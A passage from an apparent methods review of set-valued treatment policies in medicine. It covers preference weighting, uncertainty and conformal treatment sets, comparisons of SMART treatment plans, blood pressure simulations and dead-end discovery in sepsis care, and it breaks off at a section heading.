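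Practical domination is not always transitive. Take three treatments with scores of (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6), and thresholds of 0.5. The first treatment dominates the second, and the second dominates the third, but the first does not dominate the third. A doctor choosing between the first and third would see both, but adding the second to the comparison would remove the third. Lizotte and Laber propose a stricter test, in which a treatment dominates another only if it is at least as good on every outcome and better by more than the threshold on one. The program can attach a warning to treatments that are dominated under the original test but not under the stricter one.

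For later decisions, Lizotte and Laber consider only policies that a regression on a single reward could have produced. With n patients, |A| treatments and d terms in the regression, the number of these policies grows no faster than n^d × |A|^(2d). In CATIE, this restriction reduced the number of policies from more than 10^124 to 1,213 in the side-effects arm, and from 1,048,576 to 98 in the poor-response arm. This bound still grows exponentially with d, and the total number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, so they present the CATIE analysis as a proof of concept.

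The restriction also fits poorly with the reason for offering sets, which is to allow choices based on factors that the regression omits. Those choices can form a pattern that the program did not cover.

Lizotte and Laber applied the method to a simplified version of the CATIE data with 1,460 patients. They again used symptoms and BMI, but kept all five first-phase drugs separate, and they compared several ways to form the sets. In the table, "some later policy" means that a drug stays in the set if at least one permitted later policy makes it non-dominated, and "every later policy" means that it stays only if all of them do.

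| Rule for the first drug | Average number of drugs offered | Patient states with at least one drug excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed weighting | 2.26 | 100% |
| Non-dominated for some later policy | 4.14 | 68% |
| Stricter practical test, some later policy, without warned drugs | 4.30 | 55% |
| Stricter practical test, every later policy | 2.56 | 100% |

Fixed weightings often left only olanzapine, which did best on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did best on BMI. Lizotte and Laber argue that, of two acceptable rules, the one that offers more choice is preferable. But a set with more than four of the five drugs gives a doctor little help, and by this standard a program that always offered all five would do best. The last rule seems more useful because it excludes at least one drug in every state, and its recommendations remain safe, in Lizotte and Laber's sense, if the patient's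 preferences change, as long as the doctor keeps choosing from the sets. These counts do not account for uncertainty in the estimates, which Lizotte and Laber left for later work.

### Putting every preference into one reward

The strongest argument for recommending a single action instead of these sets is that the outcomes conflict only because nobody has asked the patient how much each one matters. Once the patient has answered, a program can combine the outcomes accordingly and recommend one treatment.

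The olanzapine comparison shows how this could work. Let w be the importance that a patient gives to symptoms, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to BMI. Olanzapine is better if

6.5w > 8.0(1 − w)

which holds when w is above 0.55. Laber and colleagues' rule returns the same two options to all 295 patients, whereas a question about w would separate those who should take olanzapine from those who should not.

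A simulation by Laber and colleagues is evidence against imposing one weighting on every patient, but this defence does not propose that. They compared their sets with policies that gave every patient the same weighting. When 10% of patients had effects in opposite directions, a fixed weighting worked well unless it was far from what patients wanted. When 45% or 80% did, even a slightly wrong weighting could be about as harmful as always choosing the worse treatment in the set. The sets did consistently well, but the simulation assumed that doctors choose the best treatment for the patient 75% of the time. Doctors who can do that must already know a good deal about what their patients want, and the fixed weightings made no use of this knowledge.

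Several methods do ask patients about their preferences. According to *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023), Butler and colleagues used questionnaires in 2018 to estimate each patient's weighting of the outcomes for a single decision. They analyzed the answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer a hidden trait from a person's responses. A later method extended this to two decisions and survival outcomes, and latent utility Q-learning extends it to any finite number of decisions and to more outcomes. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) allows more than two treatments at each decision and lets the patient's preferences change between decisions. All of these methods recommend one treatment for each patient.

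Another way to choose a single treatment is to limit the harm instead of weighing it against the benefit. In *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) maximise the benefit while keeping the expected risk at each decision below a preset limit. This avoids setting an exchange rate between benefit and risk, but somebody has to choose the limit, and a patient might accept slightly more risk than it allows for a much larger benefit.

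### Unknown and changing preferences

The defence assumes that patients can state their preferences precisely enough, which even experts struggle to do. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024) calls it "nearly impossible" to understand in advance how the choice of a combined score will affect the treatment strategy. *Estimation and optimization of composite outcomes* adds that a single expert-designed score ignores differences between patients. In the olanzapine example, a patient would have to compare percentile points of psychotic symptoms with percentile points of BMI.

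In 2012, Lizotte and other colleagues published an earlier method that doesn't require knowing the weighting in advance. It computes the best treatment for every possible weighting at once, so a doctor and patient can see which preferences favour which drug. This handles unknown preferences well, and is probably more useful than a set of acceptable treatments alone. For example, a patient who knows only that symptoms matter more than BMI could see whether that is enough to settle the choice.

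Knowing a patient's preferences precisely isn't enough to determine whether olanzapine is better for them, because the data leave the size of its symptom advantage uncertain. Olanzapine is better for anyone with w above 0.38 if its true advantage is 13 points, but for no one if the advantage is zero.

One of Lizotte and Laber's two other objections to the earlier method is that it considers only weighted averages, so it can never select the moderate treatment in their example. Latent utility Q-learning and APP-RL share this limitation because they also use weighted combinations. A single reward could avoid it by depending on each patient's final results and penalising a very bad score on either outcome, though researchers would have to elicit a more complicated preference.

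The other objection is that the earlier method assumes each patient's weighting of outcomes stays the same throughout treatment. A patient who has never gained weight on an antipsychotic may care little about weight gain at first and a great deal a year later. APP-RL shows that a single-action method can allow for such changes. But the value of the first treatment then depends on what the patient will want later, which the patient may not know yet. Choosing a set that is safe for every later policy doesn't require predicting this, but it excludes more drugs now.

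### When doctor and patient disagree

Even if two people's preferences are complete and stable, they do not produce a single reward when the two people disagree. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite an experiment in which patients and doctors considered six features when choosing cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about the risk of liver damage, followed by how and how often they would take the drug, the two features that doctors ranked last.

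PiPrO combines two predictions, one from a description of the case written for the community and one from a description written for physicians. It learns from feedback how much weight, α, to give the community prediction, from 0 (physicians' prediction only) to 1 (community prediction only). Templin and colleagues tested it on 10,000 invented cases, with descriptions generated by the language model Llama 3.1. They added noise to the community's feedback by reversing some answers at random, and biased the physicians' feedback towards predicting that patients would take their medication.

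As intended, α shifted weight towards the physicians when the community's feedback was noisier, and towards the community when the physicians' feedback was more biased. However, the learned value often did not give the most accurate predictions. In all four conditions where Templin and colleagues checked, predictions were best with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but the program tended to set α close to 0 or 1 when only one side's feedback was unreliable.

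The more basic problem is that every invented case has one correct outcome, which each side's feedback reports with varying accuracy. The experiment therefore tests which side is more reliable. Patients who prefer fewer injections and doctors who care more about effectiveness can both be right about the facts, and Templin and colleagues write that neither view is wrong. Learning α from reliability therefore cannot establish whose preferences should count. PiPrO also uses the same α for every case and predicts an outcome instead of choosing a series of treatments, so its results are only indirect evidence about treatment policies.

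A set also leaves the disagreement unresolved, for the doctor and patient to discuss with the estimated outcomes in front of them. It is unknown whether they would choose better that way, because Laber and colleagues and Lizotte and Laber worked from trial records and simulations. Templin and colleagues propose a test that would suit either approach. Doctors and patients would review a recommendation and record their preferences and reasons, and researchers would then follow the patients' symptoms, side effects and adherence to treatment.

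## Blood pressure, trauma and fertility treatment: sets for options the data cannot separate

The methods that produced the sets for depression, sepsis and schizophrenia treat estimated outcomes as exact. Other methods use the uncertainty in such estimates to return every treatment that might be best given the data.

One of the simplest ways to choose the set is the greatest-lower-bound rule, which Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues proposed in 2026. The program calculates a confidence interval for each treatment's expected outcome, then keeps every treatment whose upper end reaches the highest lower end. Suppose the intervals for the chance of success are 0.70–0.80 for treatment A, 0.66–0.78 for B and 0.55–0.68 for C. The highest lower end is A's, at 0.70. The program keeps A and B, whose upper ends are above 0.70, and drops C, whose upper end is 0.68. C's overlap with B doesn't matter, because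 A is very probably better than C.

A near-equality set built from the midpoints of these intervals (0.75, 0.72 and 0.615) also contains A and B, because with ε = 0.05 the minimum is 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.7125. The two kinds of set differ when the amount of data changes. The table assumes that the midpoints stay the same and the intervals narrow with the square root of the number of patients.

| Number of patients | A | B | C | Uncertainty set | Near-equality set |
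|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | 0.65–0.85 | 0.60–0.84 | 0.485–0.745 | A, B, C | A, B |
| Original | 0.70–0.80 | 0.66–0.78 | 0.55–0.68 | A, B | A, B |
| 4 times as many | 0.725–0.775 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.583–0.648 | A, B | A, B |
| 16 times as many | 0.738–0.763 | 0.705–0.735 | 0.599–0.631 | A | A, B |

More data shrinks the uncertainty set until only the best treatment and any exact ties remain. The near-equality set keeps B regardless of the amount of data, because a loss of three points is within the margin. It also excludes C in the first row, even though C could still be the best of the three.

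In the second row, the sets contain the same actions, but being included means something different in each. If the estimates are right, a doctor who picks B from the near-equality set gives up at most 5% of the best value. A doctor who picks B from the uncertainty set could give up as much as 14 points or gain as much as 8.

### Comparing treatment plans with the best one

Statisticians were already using sets of this kind to compare treatment plans in clinical trials. In *Identifying a set that contains the best dynamic treatment regimes*, Ertefaie, Wu and colleagues (2015) worked with sequential, multiple assignment, randomised trials (SMARTs). In these trials, researchers randomise patients more than once, and the later options often depend on how a patient responded to the earlier treatment.

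Artman, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2018), in *Power Analysis in a SMART Design*, describe a SMART of naltrexone, a drug that blocks some of the pleasurable effects of alcohol. Every patient began with the drug. The trial randomly assigned each patient to a strict definition of failure (two heavy drinking days within the first eight weeks) or a lenient one (five). Patients who failed either switched to a behavioural treatment or added it to the drug. Those who did well either continued with the drug alone or added telephone support. With two options at each of three points, the trial contained eight complete treatment plans.

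The plan with the best average result may have come first by chance. Ertefaie and colleagues therefore used multiple comparisons with the best, a procedure that Hsu developed in the 1980s. It keeps plan i if

θ̂ᵢ ≥ θ̂ⱼ − cᵢσᵢⱼ for every other plan j

Here θ̂ᵢ is plan i's average outcome in the trial, and σᵢⱼ is the standard error of the difference between plans i and j. The constant cᵢ sets how far plan i may trail before the procedure drops it. Statisticians choose cᵢ by simulation so that each plan would have a 95% chance of staying in the set even if all the plans were equally good. The set therefore includes the truly best plan with a probability of at least 95%.

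Suppose three plans have average scores of 70, 66 and 58, every standard error is 3, and c is 2. A plan stays in the set if its score is within 6 points of the highest, so the set contains the first two plans.

Comparing the best of the eight naltrexone plans with each of the others takes only seven tests, as *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs* (2020) points out, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. Fewer tests require a smaller correction for chance findings, which makes it easier to exclude inferior plans.

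The procedure also accounts for patients who count towards more than one plan. A patient who did well and stayed on naltrexone alone fits two plans that differ only in what they prescribe after failure. This overlap makes the estimated difference between the plans more precise than separate patients would. If it halved the standard error in the example to 1.5, a plan could trail the best by at most 3 points and stay in the set, so the plan with 66 would drop out. Separate confidence intervals, as in the greatest-lower-bound rule, do not account for the overlap.

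If the doctor picks one plan and keeps to it, small losses cannot add up as they could in the depression example, because each plan covers the whole course of treatment. Artman and colleagues suggest that doctors could choose between plans based on insurance cover, drug interactions and allergies, and *Adjusting for Partial Compliance in SMARTs* adds side effects to the list.

Artman and colleagues also warn that the best plan may be more burdensome and expensive but better by only a clinically insignificant amount. This is a reason to want a near-equality set, which the procedure does not provide, because in a large enough trial it would drop the easier plan however small the difference.

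Their own contribution addresses the opposite problem, a trial too small to exclude anything. Researchers planning a trial choose the smallest difference that matters, and the method calculates how many patients they need for a good chance of excluding every plan that is worse than the best by at least that much. Halving the difference quadruples the number of patients. Statisticians still use and extend the procedure, as *A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (2026) does for survival times.

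### Blood pressure: alternatives to the guideline

*Simulation-Based Sets of Similar-Performing Actions in Finite Markov Decision Process Models* (Marrero, 2022) uses statistical comparisons to look for treatments that perform about as well as the one recommended in the 2017 American guidelines on high blood pressure. Some doctors had criticised those guidelines as subjective and convoluted.

The model covers ten years, with one treatment decision each year. A patient can take up to five drugs, each at a half or a standard dose, which gives 21 choices. The reward for each year without a heart attack, stroke or similar event is one year of life, minus a small penalty for the burden of the drugs. At the end of the ten years, the model adds the patient's remaining life expectancy to the total. The discount factor is 0.97.

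For each year and each treatment, Marrero simulated what would happen if the patient took that treatment for the year and followed the guidelines afterwards. He divided the simulated results into 300 batches and used the variation between batches to calculate confidence intervals for the difference from the guideline's treatment. A treatment enters the set if its interval includes zero at the 5% significance level, after a correction for testing many treatments.

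He applied the method to four invented patients, none of whom smoked or had diabetes.

| Patient | Guideline | Similar-performing treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, slightly raised blood pressure | No drugs | 2 to 5 choices, at most one standard-dose and one half-dose drug |
| Aged 40, stage 1 hypertension | Drugs from year 8, when the ten-year risk passes 10% | Many more choices for seven years, then far fewer |
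| Aged 40, stage 2 hypertension | Drugs to bring blood pressure under control | Substantially fewer than at stage 1 |
| Aged 60, stage 2 hypertension | Drugs to bring blood pressure under control | Apparently fewer still |

Patients at higher risk had fewer options, as in the sepsis study. In that study, the fractional margin alone produced part of the pattern. Marrero's comparison has no such margin, so it is easier to accept his explanation that undertreatment harms high-risk patients more.

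The confidence intervals measure only the error from running a limited number of simulations, so the sets do not show how much doctors know about these treatments. Marrero could narrow the intervals by running more simulations, without new patient data, until only the guideline's own treatment and any exact ties remained in the sets. The intervals leave out uncertainty about the model, such as how much each drug reduces the risk of a stroke. Marrero suggests testing several versions of the model as future work.

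The intervals were also very narrow. With 500 batches, the widest one in the first year extended 0.008 life-years, or about three days, either side of the estimate. Marrero chose 300 batches because they gave a similar width. In practice, these are near-equality sets with a margin of a few days of life. The margin is reasonable, but it came from the number of simulations, not a medical judgement.

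The test works in both directions, so the sets would also leave out a treatment that was significantly better than the guideline's, which limits what a doctor can do with them. An earlier method by Marrero and other colleagues avoided this by comparing treatments with the best one in the model.

Each comparison also assumes a return to the guidelines the next year. Marrero concludes that a 40-year-old with slightly raised blood pressure can expect similar results over the next ten years from no treatment or one half-dose drug, but the tests covered only one year's departure from the guidelines at a time. A loss of three days from each departure would add up to a month over ten years.

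### When algorithms disagree

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues address a practical problem in which algorithms trained on the same data often recommend different treatments for the same patient. They illustrate this with simulated patients and cite a comparison by Bouvier and colleagues that described such conflicts in real data. When two treatments are equally good for a patient, different algorithms may recommend different ones.

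Disagreement can also mean that one algorithm is wrong. In the simulation, treatments 1 and 2 were equally good for about 64% of patients, and treatment 3 was best for the rest. One of the eleven algorithms, a linear form of Q-learning, almost never recommended treatment 1 or 2 to the patients who needed one of them. A doctor who saw only the conflicting recommendations could not tell whether an algorithm was wrong or the treatments were equally good.

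Learning to defer is an existing response to uncertainty in which a program either makes a recommendation or hands the decision to an expert. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues treat this as a special case of a set-valued policy, restricted to returning either a single treatment or all of them. With two treatments, the restriction makes no difference because both approaches have the same three possible outputs. With four, a deferring program has five possible outputs, while a set-valued policy has fifteen. If there are three treatments, A and B are hard to separate, and C is clearly worse, a set-valued policy can exclude C, but a program that defers returns all three.

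The method handles a single decision. It assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, and that every patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. It aims for coverage, meaning that the set contains at least one of the best treatments with a stated probability, such as 90%. *Conditional* coverage requires this for every type of patient, while *marginal* coverage requires it only on average over all patients.

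The greatest-lower-bound rule gives conditional coverage if its intervals are valid. It can exclude the best treatment only if that treatment's upper bound is too low or the highest lower bound is too high. For a 90% guarantee, each of these errors has at most a 5% chance of occurring, so the chance of either is at most 10%. Because a treatment can have the highest lower bound by luck, the researchers note that it may need to be selected on separate data.

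Sets built this way are larger than they need to be. If the estimates for two treatments are independent and equally precise, the rule excludes one treatment only when its estimate is worse by about 3.3 standard errors. A direct test of the difference, as in multiple comparisons with the best, gives the same 90% guarantee at about 1.8 standard errors. The researchers consider the rule's main difficulty to be obtaining valid intervals for flexible models.

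### Conformal prediction without known answers

The other method adapts conformal prediction, a general way to turn a program's predictions into sets with guaranteed coverage. Suppose a program diagnoses patients, and researchers have set aside 99 patients whose true diagnoses they know. For each one, they calculate a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the true diagnosis fits the program's prediction. They take the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new patient, the program returns every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold.

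If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, so the set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the program is, although a bad program produces larger sets.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across patients. Coverage could be 95% for a common type of patient and 50% for a rare one, and still average 90%. Wang and Dobriban (2026) note in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* that conditional coverage, which would hold for each type of patient, is generally impossible when patients differ on continuous measurements, unless researchers make further assumptions or accept an approximation.

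Choosing a treatment is harder than making a diagnosis because nobody observes which treatment was best. The records contain the treatment a patient received and what happened next, but not what would have happened with another treatment. There is therefore no group of patients with known best treatments from which to calculate the threshold.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use estimated answers instead. In the simulations, they divided the training data into three parts:

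1. On 40% of the data, they trained an algorithm that names a best treatment for each patient.
2. On another 40%, they trained a model that estimates the outcome of every treatment. A treatment's nonconformity score is the highest estimate among the other treatments minus its own.
3. On the last 20%, they calculated the scores of the treatments that the first algorithm named, and took the threshold from these scores.

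With estimates of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.615 for treatments A, B and C, the scores are −0.03, 0.03 and 0.135. A threshold of 0.05 would keep A and B. For any threshold of zero or higher, the method keeps exactly the treatments whose estimates are within that distance of the highest one. The result is therefore a near-equality set with a fixed margin, except that calibration chooses the margin. The margin is the same for everyone, so a patient of a rare type does not get a larger set because the data contain little about such patients.

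The size of the margin depends on how often the algorithm in the first step disagrees with the outcome model in the second. If both make the same mistake, they agree, so the margin is small and the set can exclude the best treatment while looking precise.

To guard against this, the researchers replace a fraction r of the named treatments with random ones. Random treatments tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The researchers prove that marginal coverage holds if r is high enough and random treatments score at least as high, in a statistical sense, as both the named and the truly best ones. But the required r depends on the unknown best treatments, so no one can calculate it.

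They advise choosing the r that gives the sets the highest value. This can reduce coverage, because removing a slightly inferior treatment raises a set's value. In a second simulation, raising r from 0 to 0.15 for one algorithm lowered the value from 2.51 to 2.44 but increased the share of patients whose set contained all of their best treatments from 62% to 99%.

### Valuing a set by how doctors choose

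To calculate the value of a set, the researchers need a choice function, which is an assumption about how a doctor picks from the set. They consider three. A *uniform* choice gives every treatment in the set the same probability. A choice by *past practice* gives each treatment a probability in proportion to how often doctors gave it to similar patients. The *lowest-dose* choice always takes the smallest dose in the set.

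The table applies these to the three treatments above. It assumes that doctors previously gave A to 30% of similar patients, B to 60% and C to 10%, and that A is the highest dose and C the lowest.

| Set | Uniform | Past practice | Lowest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| A, B | 0.735 | 0.730 | 0.720 |
| A, B, C | 0.695 | 0.719 | 0.615 |

Adding C lowers the value by 4 points under the uniform choice but only about 1 point under past practice, because doctors rarely gave C. In this example, the lowest dose is also the least effective treatment in each set, so the value of choosing it equals the worst-case value from the depression work.

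The uniform value is a lower bound on the real value only if doctors' choices do at least as well on the measured outcome as random draws from the set. Doctors who consistently favour gentler or cheaper treatments, as in the depression example, may do worse.

Assuming that clinicians choose within the set as they did in the past has a statistical advantage. A patient contributes to the estimate if the recorded treatment is anywhere in the set. For the set of A and B, that is 90% of patients, each with a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. For a policy that always gives A, only 30% of patients contribute, each with a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The researchers estimate the value with doubly robust methods, like the one in the sepsis study.

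The method can make a useless policy look acceptable. A program that returned every treatment for every patient would leave past practice unchanged, so its value would equal that of the doctors' recorded decisions.

### Results for simulated patients

The main simulation had 10,000 patients for training and 5,000 for testing, with four treatments and a coverage target of 90%. Treatments 1 and 2 each added 2 points to the outcome for the same group of patients, treatment 3 added 3 points for everyone else, and treatment 4 helped no one. A perfect policy would therefore score about 2.36, and choosing at random among the four treatments would score about 0.91.

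| Method | Average set size | At least one best treatment | Exactly {1, 2} when they tie | Value, uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-treatment algorithm | 1.00 | 96% | 0% | 2.29 |
| Conformal sets from it, r = 0 | 1.49 | 97% | 70% | 2.28 |
| Conformal sets from it, r = 0.1 | 1.63 | 98% | 84% | 2.28 |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 1.62 | 97% | 81% | 2.27 |
| Greatest lower bound, random forest | 2.64 | 100% | 31% | 1.51 |
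| Linear Q-learning, single treatment | 1.00 | 35% | 0% | 1.08 |
| Conformal sets from it, r = 0 | 3.45 | 100% | 0% | 1.24 |

For most patients whose two best treatments were tied, the conformal sets in the second and third rows included both, with almost no loss in value. The benefit is having a choice, since the sets did not improve the outcome over the single-treatment algorithm, which already chose a best treatment 96% of the time.

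This was an easy test, because the ties were exact and every other difference was at least 2 points, twenty times the standard deviation of the noise. Real treatments often differ by small amounts, but the simulation had no such cases.

The greatest-lower-bound rule did worse in the second simulation, which divided patients into four regions. With a linear model, its sets averaged 2.08 treatments and had a value of 1.91, compared with 2.52 for the best single-treatment algorithm. When treatment 3 was a patient's only best option, the rule returned it alone 6% of the time. The researchers think the linear model could not capture the pattern. Even so, the sets contained a best treatment for 97% of patients.

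### Fertility treatment and trauma

The fertility data cover 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation from several clinics. Ovarian stimulation is the stage of in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) in which doctors give the hormone gonadotropin to make more follicles grow. The program chose among six dose levels to maximise follicle yield. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues compared conformal sets at r = 0, 0.3 and 0.6.

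Most patients received a set of several doses. As r fell and the sets shrank, the high doses dropped out first and the middle doses stayed. The researchers see this as a trend towards lower doses that agrees with recent clinical evidence. They also estimated that always choosing the lowest dose in the set, rather than choosing uniformly from it, would help control oestradiol, a hormone linked to a dangerous overreaction of the ovaries, and reduce the yield only marginally.

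This is a good example of how a set can serve a goal that the reward omits. However, the high doses may look worse than they are. If doctors gave them to women they expected to respond poorly, for reasons missing from the records, the program would attribute the poor response to the dose. The reward also measures the number of follicles, not the chance of a birth.

The trauma study used 32,480 accident records with 31 measurements each. The decision was whether to give a massive blood transfusion, and the outcome was survival at 24 hours and 28 days. The researchers used one part of the records to learn the policies, a second to fit the models that estimate the policies' value, and a third to compare the policies. They selected the greatest-lower-bound rule with a linear model and applied it to another 6,679 patients. The rule returned both options for 15% of these patients, or about 1,000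 people, and a single recommendation for the rest.

With only two options, this is ordinary learning to defer. All the methods had similar estimated values, close to that of the doctors' own decisions. The researchers used the past-practice choice function, under which every deferred patient gets the treatment doctors would have chosen without the program. The result is therefore not evidence that the program would save lives. At most, it suggests that the program's advice for the other 85% of patients would do about as well as the doctors' decisions, if the records include the reasons for those decisions. They may not, because a doctor at the scene can see heavy bleeding that the 31 measurements may describe poorly.

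### Earlier uncertainty sets

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to introduce set-valued policies for uncertainty quantification and to formalise their evaluation. The first part of this claim is too broad, because Ertefaie and colleagues had published sets of statistically indistinguishable treatment plans eleven years earlier, and *Bayesian Set of Best Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Sample Size Determination* (2020) developed a Bayesian version.

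Those sets contain plans for a whole population, but other methods produce sets for individual patients. *Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules Using a Covariate-Specific Treatment Effect Curve* (2018) draws a confidence band around the difference between two treatments' effects as patients' characteristics change. Where the band includes zero, the data do not show which treatment is better for those patients. The 2021 sepsis method did something similar with 30 dose combinations, rejecting one only when it was worse with 99% confidence.

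The paper cites none of the earlier work on sets of treatments by Milani Fard and Pineau, Laber, Ertefaie, Tang or Marrero. Tang and colleagues had already valued each set by assuming that a treatment is chosen from it at random. The general theory of choice functions, the estimators that go with it, and the use of conformal prediction with estimated best treatments do appear to be new.

Much of the earlier work also dealt with a series of decisions, which the 2026 methods do not. Extending them to do so would not be simple, because the expected outcome of the first treatment would depend on which treatments doctors later chose from the sets. Its confidence interval would therefore depend on the choice function too.

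### Coverage from sets that are too large

A program can achieve 100% coverage by returning every treatment for every patient. The conformal method came close to this in the last row of the simulation results. Because the underlying algorithm was wrong for most patients, the method returned sets that averaged 3.45 of the four treatments. The sets always contained a best treatment, but a doctor would have learned almost nothing from them.

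The size of these sets is at least a sign that something is wrong with the algorithm. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not penalise sets for including inferior treatments, and recommend looking for sets with a high value and a reasonable size. The uniform value is the better check, because when choices within the set follow past practice, a set containing every treatment scores as well as current care.

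Uncertainty sets could be more useful with a margin, so that the program drops a treatment only when the data strongly indicate that it is worse by more than an amount that matters to patients. For the three treatments at the start, a 5% margin could mean comparing each upper end with 0.95 times the highest lower end, which is 0.665 with the original number of patients. C's upper end is 0.68, so it would stay in the set, but it would drop out with four times as many patients. B would stay in every row. More data would then remove the treatments that are worse by more than the margin and leave the near-equal ones for the doctor to choose from.

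Coverage also leaves open how bad the misses are. Wang and Dobriban study sets of possible outcomes, such as diagnoses, and show that the worst expected loss from an action is

L = L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in)

where L_in and L_out are the largest losses inside and outside the set, and α is the chance that the set misses the truth. With α = 0.05, an action that could cost at most 10 inside the set and 1,000 outside it has a worst expected loss of 59.5. Most of that comes from the 5% of cases that the set does not cover. For treatments, too, a 90% guarantee means little if the remaining 10% includes patients for whom every option in the set is dangerous.

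Their method uses the set to choose one action, without passing the choice to a person. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, do the same for problems where the outcome depends on the action, as in medicine. Their program predicts a range of outcomes for each action and takes the action whose worst predicted outcome is best. If one treatment could lead to a score anywhere from 40 to 90 and another from 55 to 70, it picks the second. It outperformed existing methods in simulations and on data from an email marketing experiment.

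These methods show that uncertainty alone does not require a program to return several treatments. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the records, a cautious single recommendation may serve the patient better than an unguided choice from the set. The case for the set is stronger when the doctor has relevant information that the program lacks, such as an allergy or how a trauma patient looks on arrival. None of these studies measured how often that happens, because they used records and simulations. The experiments on prediction sets discussed later did have people make the choice.

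## Intensive care: identifying treatments to avoid

A program can also list the treatments that look too dangerous and leave the doctor to choose among the rest. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this called dead-end discovery. They applied it to sepsis, where the treatments were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, like the AI Clinician's.

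This approach assumes that hospital records may show that some treatments are dangerous even when they contain too little data to show which is best. To establish that one dose is the best of 25, researchers need to know how patients fare on all 25. But if 20 similar patients received a dose and 16 died, a doctor has reason to be wary of it, even without knowing which of the other 24 is best.

### Dead-ends and rescue states

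In this model, a patient's stay ends in either recovery or death. A dead-end is an earlier state from which death is certain whatever treatments the doctors give, so every treatment leads to death or to another dead-end. A rescue state is one from which recovery is certain if the doctors choose the right treatment at every step, but a wrong treatment can take the patient out of it. Most patients are in neither kind of state.

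The idea comes from research on programs that learn by trial and error. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent can keep acting long after it has lost any chance of success. A Microsoft patent application, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), points out that an agent learns almost nothing useful during that time.

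### Separate rewards for death and recovery

To find dead-ends, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues set up two artificial decision problems with the same states, treatments and transition probabilities. The first gives a reward of −1 for death, the second gives +1 for recovery, and all other rewards in both are 0. Neither uses discounting, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a death that is certain to occur in eighteen steps would have a value of about −0.83 instead of −1.

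Let Q_D∗(s,a) be the optimal value of treatment a in the first problem. Since the only possible totals are −1 and 0, the expected total is minus the probability of death. The Bellman equation assumes that every later treatment is the one that best avoids death, so −Q_D∗ is the *minimum* probability of death after treatment a. It has three parts:

−Q_D∗ = F_D + P_D + M_D

F_D is the probability that the treatment leads straight to death, and P_D the probability that it leads to a dead-end. M_D is the probability that the patient reaches some other state and eventually dies despite the best possible care.

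Suppose a dose leads to immediate death in 10% of cases, to a dead-end in 30%, and to a rescue state in 20%. In the other 40%, it leads to a state from which a quarter of patients die even with the best treatment. The minimum probability of death is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

In the second problem, the optimal value Q_R∗(s,a) is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in recovery or death, Q_R∗ equals 1 + Q_D∗, so the second problem adds no information when the values are exact. When the values are estimated, it can be used to check the first.

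### A cap on how often to choose a treatment

The security rule limits the probability with which a policy may choose each treatment:

π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D∗(s,a)

If Q_D∗ is −0.8, at least 80% of patients who receive the treatment will die, so the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule guarantees what Fatemi and colleagues call treatment security, which means that if a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with probability at least λ, the policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. The guarantee holds because M_D is never negative, so −Q_D∗ is at least P_D + F_D, and the cap is at least as strict as security requires. In the example with a minimum risk of 0.5, security would allow the dose up to 60% of the time, while the rule allows it at most 50%.

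A cap is looser than a shield, which blocks an unsafe action outright. The looser limit suits an agent that is still exploring. In the patent application, every estimate starts at 0, so every action has no limit at first, and the caps tighten as the agent discovers which actions are dangerous.

The rule makes less sense for a doctor choosing a treatment. Suppose 90% of patients recover with treatment A and 20% with treatment B, and the rest die at once. The doctor should always choose A, but the rule allows A at most 90% of the time. Giving B to the other 10% of patients would reduce average survival from 90% to 83%. A policy that always chooses the same treatment in a given situation satisfies the rule only where that treatment carries no unavoidable risk of death.

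Sometimes no policy satisfies it. If there are four treatments and each has a Q_D∗ of −0.8, the caps add up to 80%, but the probabilities of choosing the treatments must add up to 100%. This happens whenever the treatments' best achievable chances of recovery average less than one divided by the number of treatments, which is 4% for 25 doses.

The limit therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the treatments. If only one treatment is available and it has a 10% chance of recovery, its cap is 10%, which no policy can respect. If the designer splits it into ten almost identical doses, each with the same chance of recovery, the caps add up to 100%, so a secure policy exists even though the patient's prospects are unchanged.

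Fatemi and colleagues prove that any policy within the caps is secure, but do not specify what to do when no policy can stay within them. A program could scale the caps up until they add to 100%, but this would give each of the four treatments a probability of 25%, which exceeds the original caps. Picking the treatment with the lowest risk of death would be more sensible. In a true dead-end, every cap is 0 and every treatment has the same value, so the doctor would have to choose on other grounds, such as comfort.

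### From a small grid to patient records

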